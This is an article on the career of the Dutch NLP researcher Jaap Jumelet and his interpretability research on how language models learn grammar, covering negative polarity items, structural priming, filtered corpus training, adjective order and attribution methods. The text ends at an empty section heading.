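# Jaap Jumelet: career and research on grammar in language models

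## Studies in Utrecht and Amsterdam and the first research with Dieuwke Hupkes, to 2020

Jaap Jumelet is a Dutch researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with human language. He studies what language models learn about grammar and how far researchers can trust the methods they use to look inside those models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from their context, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on them. Jumelet studied artificial intelligence in Utrecht and Amsterdam, published his first paper in 2018 and defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam in December 2024. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Groningen, where he works on language acquisition and the differences between languages, according to his page on the website of his research group, InCLow. His thesis won the 2025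 dissertation award of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), for which 17 theses from 12 countries competed, according to EurAI's page about him. His ACL Anthology author page lists eight papers with Willem Zuidema and six with Dieuwke Hupkes, five of them from 2021 or earlier.

### From formal grammar to neural networks

In his doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) traces his interest in the structure of language to his bachelor's programme in Utrecht. Students there learned formal theories of syntax and meaning, along with proof systems and set theory, well before they heard of neural networks. They also spent far more time on Prolog and Haskell than on Python. Haskell is a functional language, and in Prolog the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. The approach suited him, but he was puzzled by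 how little contact it had with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which was becoming popular at the time.

The master's programme in Amsterdam focused much more on deep learning, and around 2017 Jumelet was looking for research that connected the two. He found it in a course where Hupkes, then a doctoral student at the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), discussed a recent paper on grammar in neural networks. He approached her, and their work together became his first publication. In the preface, he also thanks "Jelle" for guidance in the final year of his master's. This is Willem Zuidema, an associate professor at the institute, who goes by Jelle according to ILLC's *People*. Zuidema later supervised Jumelet's doctorate.

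Hupkes had come to the same subject after studying physics. Her doctoral project, also under Zuidema, began in 2015 as a plan for a program that would analyse the meaning of sentences by combining symbolic knowledge of language with neural networks (Hupkes, 2020, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*). She later became a research scientist at Meta AI.

The paper from the course was *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016). An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. Linzen and colleagues tested whether such a network could choose between a singular and a plural verb when other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". They trained a small LSTM directly on this choice, using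 examples from Wikipedia. It made errors in only 0.83% of cases overall, but most sentences are easy. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the error rate rose to about 6%, and it reached 17.6% with four such nouns between the subject and the verb.

An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, scoring below chance on the harder cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn such dependencies. That conclusion did not last, because in 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues obtained more promising results from an LSTM trained only as a language model on Wikipedia text. They released the model, which had two layers of 650 units each, and Jumelet's first two studies both rely on it.

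Jumelet recalls that the models of 2018 were over a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT, and that interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, was only "a small niche" of the field. Because the models were small, a master's student could study their inner workings on modest hardware.

### Three ways to examine a model

The sentence "The keys next to the cabinet are" illustrates the methods in this work. Given the first six words, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The LSTM computes these probabilities from its running memory. A Transformer, the network type behind current language models, can use all the earlier words directly, which helps when the relevant words are far apart.

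The simplest test uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is grammatical. Here one sentence ends in "are" and the other in "is", and the model passes if it gives "are" the higher probability. The singular noun "cabinet" right before the verb makes the test informative, because a rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" would give the wrong answer. Linguists call a noun in this position an attractor. The test works for any architecture because it doesn't require access to the inside of the model, but it can't show how the model produces its answer.

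A model that gets the verb right must encode the information that "keys" is plural. To find it, researchers record the model's internal states for many singular and plural nouns and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new nouns, grammatical number can be read from those states. *Finding Structure in Language Models* stresses that this does not show that the model uses the information when it predicts a verb.

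Feature attribution explains a prediction by scoring how much each input word raised or lowered the probability of a particular output. In the example, "keys" should get a positive score for "are" and "cabinet" a negative one. Most attribution methods estimate what would change if a word were absent, and they often disagree because there are many ways to make a word absent.

### Negative polarity items, 2018

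Jumelet's first study was on negative polarity items, which, unlike agreement, involve meaning as well as sentence structure. These are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. For example, "He didn't buy any books" is correct English, but "He did buy any books" is not. The word that creates the context, here the negation, is called the licensor, and the part of the sentence where it has this effect is its scope.

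Linguists have no complete theory of which contexts allow words like "any". One hypothesis is that they are contexts in which a statement about a group also holds for its subgroups. "Every student left" implies "Every tall student left", and "Every student with any sense left" is acceptable. But "most" also allows "any" without supporting that inference. A rival hypothesis is that they are contexts that leave the truth of a statement open, as "doubt" does. But "Only Bob ate fish" implies that Bob ate fish, and "Only Bob ate any fish" is still acceptable.

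In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) studied only "any" and six related expressions, such as "anybody" and "anywhere", licensed by "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody", because they could find those cases reliably in a corpus. They used 11.2 million sentences from Google Books, each with a parse tree, a diagram that groups the words into phrases. They defined six tree patterns in which a negation stands beside a phrase it governs, and took that phrase as the negation's scope. In "Bill did not buy any books", the scope is "buy any books". The patterns matched 112,299 sentences.

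They then rewrote each sentence by deleting or replacing the licensor, by replacing "any" with "some", or by doing both, and compared the four versions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the words of a sentence, and the probability of "any" or "some" given the words before it. The sharpest contrast in the study was that "any" was far more probable after a negation than without one. But the paper points out a weakness in this comparison, which is that removing the negation from a real sentence often leaves an odd sentence. Even with the polarity item left out, the original had the lower perplexity in 92.7% of cases. It is fairer to compare "any" with "some" in the same rewritten sentence. With the negation gone, "any" had the lower perplexity in only 17.3% of cases and the higher probability in only 19.1%, so the model's preference for "any" did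 depend on the licensor.

The effect faded as the distance between the two grew. Nearly half of the pairs (47.2%) were two positions apart, as in "not buy any", and these accounted for most of the result. A model that had only learned which words tend to occur close together would show much the same pattern.

In the second experiment, Jumelet and Hupkes trained a probe to label each word from the LSTM's internal state just after reading it. The probe chose among five labels: before the scope, the licensor, inside the scope, the polarity item and after the scope. They used a linear classifier because the LSTM's own output layer is linear, so whatever the probe can read is in principle available to the model when it predicts a word. The probe labelled 89.7% of words correctly, compared with 72.5% for a baseline that added up standard word vectors without a language model. In a separate check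 on 3,000 sentences, the probe labelled every word correctly in 56.8% of sentences and the baseline in 22.1%. The probe was less accurate on words after the scope, at 75.2%.

This is decent evidence that the LSTM tracks more than a bag of words, but weaker evidence that it tracks syntax. The baseline ignores word order, so it is easy to beat. In all three of the successful examples printed in the paper, the scope ends at a comma or at "and", so the probe may have relied on those cues. Jumelet and Hupkes were also cautious about how far their results reached. They called for a wider range of constructions and a comparison with human judgments, and thought that a purpose-built artificial dataset might be necessary.

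### Generalised Contextual Decomposition, 2019

A probe tests one idea at a time and must be trained again for each. In *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes wanted a method that could trace any prediction back to its sources without further training. They took it as established that language models learn grammatical patterns, and asked what information the models use to produce them.

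Their starting point was Contextual Decomposition, which James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu had published the year before. Take the sentence "The boys near the car greet", and suppose we want to know what "boys" contributes to the verb. The LSTM's memory at any point is a long list of numbers, *h*. The method runs the network as usual but splits *h* into two parts:

*h* = *β* + *γ*

Here *β* is what stems from "boys", the phrase in focus, and *γ* is what stems from everything else. At the end the network turns *h* into a score *z* for each word in the vocabulary, by multiplying it with a fixed matrix *D* and adding a constant *b*. The score therefore splits as well:

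*z* = *Dβ* + *Dγ* + *b*

The first term is the contribution of "boys" to "greet", or to "greets".

Keeping *β* and *γ* apart would be easy if the network only added. But an LSTM also passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, and its gates use multiplication to control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. For the curved functions, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The method adds the function's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages these changes over every possible order. The resulting shares add up exactly to the function's output.

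The multiplications then produce cross-terms, 15 of them for the gates that update the memory. Each describes an interaction between the phrase in focus, the other words and the intercepts. Intercepts are constants that the network learns in training and adds regardless of the input, so they amount to the model's built-in biases. Murdoch and colleagues attributed only 5 of the 15 terms to the phrase, those in which it interacts with itself or with an intercept.

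Jumelet and colleagues generalised this choice by letting the researcher decide which interactions count. Their main setting also credits the phrase when its information passes through a gate that other words control. The older rule discarded that information, but the verb's number depends on "boys" alone, and the words in between determine when it is needed. Of two further settings, one puts the intercepts in focus instead of any word, and the other leaves out every interaction with them.

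The table gives the percentage of sentences like "The boys near the car greet" in which the correct verb form scored higher, first for the whole model and then for separate parts of the decomposition.

| Subject, attractor | Whole model | Subject | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
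| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

Plural verbs clearly come from plural subjects, since accuracy goes up to 100% when the subject is isolated. For singular verbs, the intercepts alone yield the correct form almost every time, and without them the singular subject is a poor predictor. Jumelet and colleagues called this default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts the singular unless there is enough evidence for a plural. The singular is the default even though the plural forms of these verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text.

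The second case was gender, in sentences like "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". Since "he" would be an equally good continuation, the probabilities alone are not very informative, but the decomposition can show where the prediction came from. Words for women raised the score of "she", and words for men raised that of "he", so the model did connect pronouns with the right people. But the intercepts alone favoured "he" in every sentence. The whole model favoured "he" in only 1.2% of cases with two unambiguously female people, but in 84.6% of cases with two stereotypically female occupations, such as nurse and housekeeper. The masculine default was strong enough to override the stereotype. This time the default was also the more frequent form, with "he" nearly four times as common as "she" in training, and the paper leaves open what makes a category the default.

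The size of the effect depends on a technical convention. Murdoch and colleagues had always put the intercepts first when averaging over orders, which inflates the intercepts' share. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the consequences only after peer review and recalculated everything with all orders included. The conclusions held, but some of the numbers changed a lot. For singular subjects with a plural attractor, accuracy without the intercepts rose from 14.3% to 60.5%. The existence of a default therefore seems more certain than any particular measurement of it. Hupkes devoted a chapter of her own thesis to the method.

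### diagNNose and the step to attention

The code from these projects grew into diagNNose, an open-source Python library that Jumelet presented in a single-author paper (Jumelet, 2020). The library combines minimal-pair tests, probes and attribution, and handles LSTMs and Transformers through the same interface. Jumelet optimised it for consumer hardware because he had little computing power when he wrote it. Its version of Contextual Decomposition was the first that did not depend on one fixed network structure.

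As a demonstration, he compared the Gulordava LSTM with the Transformers BERT, RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa (a smaller network trained to imitate RoBERTa). These Transformers fill in a hidden word using the context on both sides of it. They generally did better than the LSTM. All four models had more trouble with sentences such as "The women near John remember", where a name separates a plural subject from its verb. On these, BERT scored 88.4% and the LSTM 68.9%, while RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa fell below the LSTM, at 65.9% and 32.4%. Attribution scores for one of DistilRoBERTa's errors suggested that the subject had contributed too little to outweigh the other words, but a single example is not enough to explain the pattern.

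In a follow-up, *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021), Kersten, Wong and colleagues, including Jumelet and Hupkes, tested whether the decomposition gives sensible answers for models with attention, the mechanism by which Transformers look back at earlier words. They started with an LSTM with a single attention component added, rather than a Transformer, so that a comparison with an ordinary LSTM would isolate the effect of attention. They worked out how to split the additional operations into *β* and *γ*, trained both types of network on English and on Dutch Wikipedia text, and checked whether the subject contributed more to the matching verb form than to the wrong one.

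Accuracies were broadly similar in the two languages. For English sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, the attention model chose the right verb in 82.5% of cases, but the subject's attribution favoured that verb in only 8.8%. The ordinary LSTM's figures were 93.3% and 54.6%. In Dutch, the attention model's attributions were also poor on this construction (20.7%), though they were better on some longer sentences. This looks like the singular default again, but the accuracies show no matching bias towards singular verbs.

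Either the model obtained the verb's number from somewhere other than the subject, or the decomposition attributed it to the wrong words. The second explanation is plausible because the new rules for attention assign every interaction between the phrase and its surroundings to the surroundings. The 2019 paper had relaxed a similarly strict rule because it lost information. Kersten and colleagues left the cause open and proposed checking their results against other attribution methods.

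## Doctoral research in Amsterdam: what language models learn about grammar, 2020 to 2024

The ILLC offered Jumelet a doctoral position that let him choose his own topics. Zuidema supervised him and Raquel Fernández co-supervised, according to the university's announcement of the defence. Jumelet spent three months in Trento, Italy, at the invitation of Jakub Szymanik, who worked with him on the first and last papers of the doctorate. He defended his thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, on 10 December 2024.

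In his thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet investigates whether language models understand grammatical structure in a way comparable to humans. The thesis contains seven papers in three parts. Two papers look for structure in models' predictions, three connect the models' behaviour to the text they learned from, and two use artificial languages to test methods for explaining models. In the acknowledgements, he calls being a doctoral candidate in these years "a blessing and a curse". Interpretability had become one of the busiest topics in AI, but he found it hard to keep up with new papers, and he thought commercial interests drove the field more than concern for ethical and fair AI.

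### Structural priming

People tend to reuse a sentence structure that they have just heard or read. Psycholinguists call this structural priming. English has two ways to describe the same throw:

- The guest threw the pot to the lady (prepositional object).
- The guest threw the lady the pot (double object).

Someone who has just read "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" is more likely to say "threw the pot to the lady". After "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken", "threw the lady the pot" becomes more likely. Researchers call the earlier sentence the prime and the later one the target. In these examples, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs, so repeated words can't explain the effect. Psycholinguists therefore take the effect as evidence that people represent the structure of a sentence separately from its words.

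Arabella Sinclair suggested looking for the same effect in language models. She concentrated on the test sentences and Jumelet on the measure, and they published the results with Zuidema and Fernández as *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2022. Their measure compares the same target after two different primes:

Priming Effect = log *P*(target | same-structure prime) − log *P*(target | other-structure prime)

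*P*(target | prime) is the probability that the model assigns to the target when it follows the prime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "The guest threw the pot to the lady" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ after "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". The natural logarithms are about −40.3 and −41.4, so the Priming Effect is their difference, 1.1. An effect of zero would mean that the structure of the prime made no difference. Both structures need testing because some models assign a higher probability to any target that follows a particular structure, such as a double object. These models show a positive effect for one structure and a negative effect for the other.

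Sinclair and colleagues used templates to create about 1.3 million sentence pairs, which also covered active and passive structures. In the core set, prime and target shared no nouns or verbs and contained none that people commonly associate with each other. Most of the 11 Transformers showed some priming for most structures, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, showed a positive effect for all four. The smaller of these two, GPT2-large, assigned the target a higher probability after a prime with the same structure in 60.5% of cases for active sentences and 81.0% for passive ones. Chance would be 50%, so the effect on active sentences was modest.

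Further tests on GPT2-large found several effects known from humans. Priming weakened when other sentences stood between prime and target, and grew stronger when the two shared words or had words of similar meaning. Five primes in a row had more effect than one, but the comparison was always with a single prime of the other structure, so the longer context could explain part of the increase. Priming also persisted when one sentence contained a longer phrase, such as "a lady with a red bag", which suggests that the model represents phrases as well as the order of word types. Nonsensical primes such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" still prime people, but in GPT2-large the effect turned negative for two of the four structures.

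### The inverse frequency effect

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair continued this work in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), which became the third chapter of *Finding Structure in Language Models*. They measured priming word by word in eight models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with about seven billion parameters, using sentences of the "threw the pot" type. Depending on the model, only 26 to 38% of the core items showed positive priming in both directions. The newer models were more lopsided than GPT2-large. They leaned towards the double object, whereas people show stronger priming for the prepositional object.

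Shared words made priming stronger and more balanced. A shared noun raised only the probability of that noun, but a shared verb also helped the model predict the nouns that followed it. Repeated prepositions and determiners such as "to" and "the" also had a large effect, although they matter little in experiments with people. This casts some doubt on the high figure for passives in the earlier study, because a passive prime and a passive target always share the word "by".

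Surprising primes influenced the models more than ordinary ones did, as they do with humans. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect. Priming was stronger when the model assigned the prime a low probability, and when the verb in the prime normally appears in the other structure. In a regression on 30,000 items, these two factors, together with shared words and similarity of meaning, explained about a quarter of the variation. Shared words mattered most and similarity of meaning much less.

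The inverse frequency effect helps to separate two theories of priming, as *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains. One theory is that a structure stays active for a while after use. The other is that people adjust their expectations after each sentence, and do so more when the sentence surprises them. Only the second theory predicts the effect, though both mechanisms may be at work.

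It is less clear why a language model behaved this way, since its parameters didn't change between prime and target. Jumelet and colleagues suggested that human adjustment leaves a pattern in written text, which models then learn. Zhenghao Zhou, Robert Frank and Thomas McCoy pursued another possibility, that models correct their errors while reading a prompt, in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (2025). According to *Finding Structure in Language Models*, they found similarities between priming and in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers would have to remove patterns from the training text and train new models to find out which patterns are necessary for priming, and Jumelet had no time to do this during the doctorate.

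Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) examines priming in sentences that models generate, which Jumelet and colleagues had proposed as a next step. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) applies priming scores to 24 models, including Qwen3 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It uses garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis.

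### Polarity items and monotonicity, 2021

Jumelet had already removed sentences from training text in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), written with Milica Denić, Szymanik, Hupkes and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld. They returned to the negative polarity items of his 2018 paper and tested whether models have a general category of contexts that allow such words.

The candidate was monotonicity. Linguists call a context downward monotone if a statement about a group implies the same statement about its subgroups, as "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Earlier experiments had found that people's judgments of these inferences predict how acceptable they find "any" in the same context.

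Jumelet and colleagues trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text and tested them on nine types of downward monotone context, including negation, conditionals and adverbs such as "rarely". Each test sentence had a nearly identical partner that was not downward monotone. A probe on the model's internal state just before the polarity item distinguished the two with 97% accuracy. The probe could have done this by using a separate signal for each type of context, so they also trained it on eight types and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy then ranged from 66% for superlatives to 97% for negative determiners such as "no", which suggests that the contexts share a signal to varying degrees.

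They also developed a way to check whether the model uses what the probe finds. To predict a word, the LSTM compares its internal state with a list of numbers for that word, and the probe is a list of the same length. If word prediction and the probe rely on the same information, the lists for polarity items such as "any" and "ever" should resemble the probe's. Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by this resemblance, and the median rank of 11 polarity items was 9. This partly answers the usual objection that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, though a resemblance does not establish cause.

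The strongest evidence came from retraining. Jumelet and his colleagues removed every sentence that contained one of 40 polarity expressions and trained new models. The probe still reached 95%, so the models don't need polarity items to learn the category. Then they removed polarity items from one type of context at a time. For the affected context, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the polarity item in the right sentence fell by 2 to 15 percentage points. For conditionals, it fell from 80% to 65%.

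Jumelet and colleagues called these declines slight, which seems to understate the one for conditionals. The resemblance to the probe also weakened considerably in some cases. With ordinary negation, the median rank went from 28 to 1,152, but chance would be about 25,000, so much of the connection remained. Jumelet and colleagues left open whether the models had learned anything about inference or only some other property these contexts share.

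### Filtered Corpus Training, 2024

Steinert-Threlkeld and Jumelet turned this approach into a general method, Filtered Corpus Training. They tested it with Abhinav Patil, whose master's thesis provided the first draft of the paper, and five others. They wanted to find out whether models can learn a construction from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction but still give information about it.

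A filter removes every training sentence in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as "of lights" does in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The remaining sentences still include such phrases in objects, and verbs that agree with simple subjects. To choose "doesn't" over the incorrect "don't" in the example, the model has to combine the two patterns.

Patil and colleagues wrote 15 filters for a Wikipedia corpus of about three million sentences. They cut every version of the corpus to the same length, 2.4 million sentences. They trained five LSTMs and five Transformers on each version, including the unfiltered one, for a total of 160 models of nearly equal size. They tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each.

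Filtering lowered accuracy on the affected constructions by an average of only 5.4 points for LSTMs and 4.6 for Transformers. This difference was not significant, although the Transformers predicted text clearly better, with a perplexity of 47.1 against 53.6 for the LSTMs. Low perplexity is therefore not a reliable sign that a model generalises well.

Some losses were much larger than the averages, and neither type of network consistently lost less. When trained without sentences that have prepositional phrases in their subjects, the LSTMs lost 23.2 points and the Transformers 7.9. In "Only Bill would ever complain", the word "only" makes "ever" acceptable. When trained without sentences of this kind, the LSTMs lost 6.9 points and the Transformers 29.3.

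Accuracy can also stay the same while a model's confidence falls. For pairs such as "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" and "Ann thinks that herself looks like Sue", both networks still chose correctly every time after filtering, but the average difference in log probability between the two sentences fell from 8.3 to less than 5.

Patil and colleagues deliberately made their filters broad, but a few direct examples may still have remained in the training data. Most of the filters relied on automatic grammatical analysis. When Patil and colleagues tested them on the BLiMP sentences they were meant to catch, the filters recognised between 92 and 100%, depending on the test set.

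Other researchers have still adopted the method. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, describe it as its own line of research, with applications to expressions such as "let alone".

### Adjective order

English speakers say "big red car" rather than "red big car", but the less usual order is rarely an outright error, and context can reverse the preference. Linguists have proposed many explanations, and the best combination accounts for only 71% of the orders people use. Szymanik suggested testing language models on the problem, and he, Jumelet, Zuidema and Lisa Bylinina published the results as *Black Big Boxes* (2024).

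They collected 2,678 sentences with two adjectives before a noun, swapped the adjectives, and checked whether a model gave the original order the higher probability. The models came from the Pythia family, whose models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Their training text, The Pile, is public, so they could count how often each pair of adjectives occurred in each order. The table shows how often each method picked the original order.

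| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Shorter adjective first | 49.6 |
| Adjective most associated with the noun next to it | 62.4 |
| More subjective adjective first (1,005 pairs only) | 69.3 |
| Order more frequent in the training text | 90.3 |
| Largest Pythia model, phrase alone | 91.6 |
| Largest Pythia model, whole sentence | 94.1 |

The model did far better than any of the linguistic explanations, but hardly better than counting. It also learned the preference within about the first 1.4% of training.

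This doesn't prove that the model only memorised pairs, because the counts also reflect whatever principles writers follow when they order adjectives. The better test is a pair the model has never seen, but only four of the 2,678 pairs were missing from The Pile. Jumelet and colleagues therefore tested versions of two models saved during the first tenth of training, using pairs that had not yet occurred in either order. Accuracy peaked at about 85%, then declined as fewer pairs remained unseen. They described this as limited generalisation.

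The effect of context was further evidence that the models do more than count. The original sentence strengthened the preference for the right order in 65.1% of cases, compared with 39.6% for randomly chosen contexts. The subtitle of the paper's first version was a question about whether language models "hide a theory of adjective order". A later version no longer treats the models as explanations of adjective order.

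### Generalisation or memorisation

Models handled constructions missing from their training text well, yet simple counts accounted for most of their performance on adjective order. These results are hard to reconcile, and the conclusion of *Finding Structure in Language Models* offers two possible explanations. A closer analysis of the training text might show that the apparent generalisation was memorisation. Or adjective order might be a special case, because it concerns pairs of neighbouring words, which may keep a model from forming a more abstract rule. Jumelet proposes using artificial corpora with fully known statistics to decide between them.

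People both follow general principles and reuse memorised word sequences, and Jumelet and colleagues pointed out that nobody has measured the balance between the two for adjective order. Partial reliance on memory therefore does not necessarily make a model different from a person.

In October 2026, researchers at Yale University went looking for the indirect evidence itself. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used the same Wikipedia corpus, type of Transformer and 15 phenomena as Patil and colleagues. One of them was Robert Frank, who had been on Jumelet's doctoral committee. Their tool was influence functions, which estimate how much a single training sentence contributes to a model's behaviour. If *L* is the model's error on a set of minimal pairs, then leaving out sentence *i* changes it by approximately

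Δ*L* ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of training sentences. The term *g*ᵢ describes how the error on sentence *i* depends on the model's parameters, and *q* does the same for the minimal pairs. *H* corrects for the way the parameters jointly affect the training error. A large positive value marks a sentence that helped. Computing *H*⁻¹ exactly is not feasible for such a model, so Dai and colleagues approximated it and adjusted the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

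For each phenomenon they took the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model without them. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss occurred for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon barely affected the others, so their influence was largely specific to that phenomenon.

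The sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, but at the median they met parts of the construction's structural definition 4.7 times as often. This makes it more plausible that the models in Filtered Corpus Training generalised rather than merely memorised words that go together.

Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the corpus when they retrained the models, so their experiment shows only that indirect evidence matters to a model that also has direct evidence. A stricter test would remove both. The largest losses also tended to occur in constructions that the models had not learned well before.

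Two other papers from 2026 are more reserved. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* also found that direct examples had only a limited effect, which varied with the construction and the model. But it notes that filtering out complex questions leaves a simpler corpus, which may make the rule easier to learn. *Under the Influence* questions whether success on filtered corpora is genuine generalisation. It contrasts these results with an experiment that inserted invented words into the training text. In that experiment, models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

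Dai and colleagues did not test adjective order. In the thesis, Jumelet and his co-authors had suggested doing so by removing every sentence with two adjectives before a noun from the training data, training a new model on the rest, and checking whether it still assigns a higher probability to "big red car" than to "red big car".

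## Doctoral research in Amsterdam: testing the methods that explain models, 2021 to 2024

*Finding Structure in Language Models* distinguishes plausible explanations of a model's behaviour, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually computes. Suppose an attribution method gives "keys" the highest score for influence on a model's prediction of "are" in "The keys next to the cabinet are". Anyone who knows English grammar will find this convincing, but the model may have relied on something else. Faithfulness is difficult to check because researchers usually do not know beforehand how a model arrived at a prediction.

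Researchers can work around this by removing the words that a method ranks highest and seeing how much the prediction changes, or by building a small network by hand so that they know exactly how it works. They can also train a network on data for which only one solution works. Jumelet and Zuidema tried this last approach in 2023, first with small artificial languages and then with artificial text much closer to English.

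### Feature interactions

Most attribution methods explain a prediction as a sum of scores, one for each word. Such a sum can't show that two words matter only in combination. In an artificial language whose strings must begin with two identical letters, such as "aabcb", whether the first "a" is correct depends on the letter after it. Nested structures contain many such dependencies. In "[()()]", each closing bracket belongs to a particular opening bracket, and other brackets may stand between them. Similarly, a verb must agree with its subject even when a clause separates them. If researchers could measure which parts of the input a model combines, they might recover the structure it has learned.

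Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared several methods for measuring these interactions. They used three artificial languages: the one with two identical letters, strings of nested round and square brackets, and palindromes, in which the second half mirrors the first. Each has a short probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. The grammar for brackets is

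*S* → [*S*] | (*S*) | *SS* | *ε*

which means that a string can be another string in square or round brackets, two strings in a row, or nothing at all. Jumelet and Zuidema generated strings of at most 20 symbols, damaged some of them slightly, and trained small networks to tell valid strings from damaged ones. They reported results for LSTMs with a single layer of 20 units, and Transformers behaved similarly. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test strings.

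Jumelet and Zuidema reasoned that a network can only achieve a perfect score by following the rules of the grammar. A faithful method should then find the strongest interactions between symbols that the rules connect, such as the two brackets of a pair. In the bracket language, however, a network could get a perfect score just by counting, because they damaged a string by changing one bracket into another, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A network that only counted would treat all closing brackets of the same type alike. Some methods did find the correct pairs, which suggests that the LSTM matched them, but this evidence comes from the methods being tested.

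One of these methods, the Shapley Interaction Index, extends the rule from game theory that Jumelet had used in 2019. For two symbols *i* and *j*, it calculates

*v*(both) − *v*(only *i*) − *v*(only *j*) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the network's output, and averages the result over all selections of the other symbols. The result is zero if the effects of the two symbols simply add up. A simpler method, group ablation, removes both symbols at once and records how much the output changes. In practice, removing a symbol usually means replacing it with something neutral, and it is not obvious what counts as neutral. Jumelet and Zuidema tried zeros, symbols from other strings and, for the bracket language, the other type of bracket.

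They then ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others. A score of 1 means the correct partner always came first, and random values would score about 0.5. The table shows the scores for the two nested languages and for a later test on English. Each column names the replacement used.

| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type | Palindromes, zeros | Palindromes, valid strings | English, zeros |
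|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| Shapley-Taylor Index (a variant) | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.472 | 0.999 | 0.741 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.577 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.439 | not tested |

The choice of replacement mattered as much as the choice of method. With zeros, every method did poorly on the nested languages, but with a suitable replacement three of them found practically all the correct pairs. Integrated Hessians and Archipelago did not. The first uses second derivatives of the network's output, and the second sorts symbols into groups and measures each group by itself. Both failed consistently only on the nested languages, although the paper concludes that they consistently fail. On strings that begin with two identical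 letters, each scored a perfect 1 with one kind of replacement and about 0.3 or less with another.

The perfect scores on brackets are partly due to the choice of replacement. Changing one round bracket to a square one breaks a string, but changing both brackets of a pair keeps it valid, so the replacement almost contains the rule the method is supposed to find. Jumelet and Zuidema noted that the English equivalent is unclear. A more general option is to draw replacements from valid strings that share the remaining symbols. With these, the three successful methods still scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on brackets. Doing this in English would require a second language model to suggest suitable words.

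For the test on English, they used a RoBERTa model further trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on, according to an automatic parser. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", "sugar" depends on "mixed". The sentences had at most 14 words because the computation required by the Shapley methods doubles with every extra word. The best combination, group ablation with a padding symbol as the replacement, scored 0.757, well above chance. However, zeros, which had done so badly on the nested languages, were now among the best replacements.

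One explanation is that results from small artificial languages don't carry over to English. Another is that the methods work, but the model relies less on these dependencies than expected. The experiment can't distinguish between them because the parser's analysis describes the structure of the sentence, and nobody knows whether the model follows that analysis. Jumelet and Zuidema considered the difficulty of carrying results over from small, controlled settings to large models a key open problem for explanation methods, and called it the Attribution Generalisation problem.

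### Text from a known grammar

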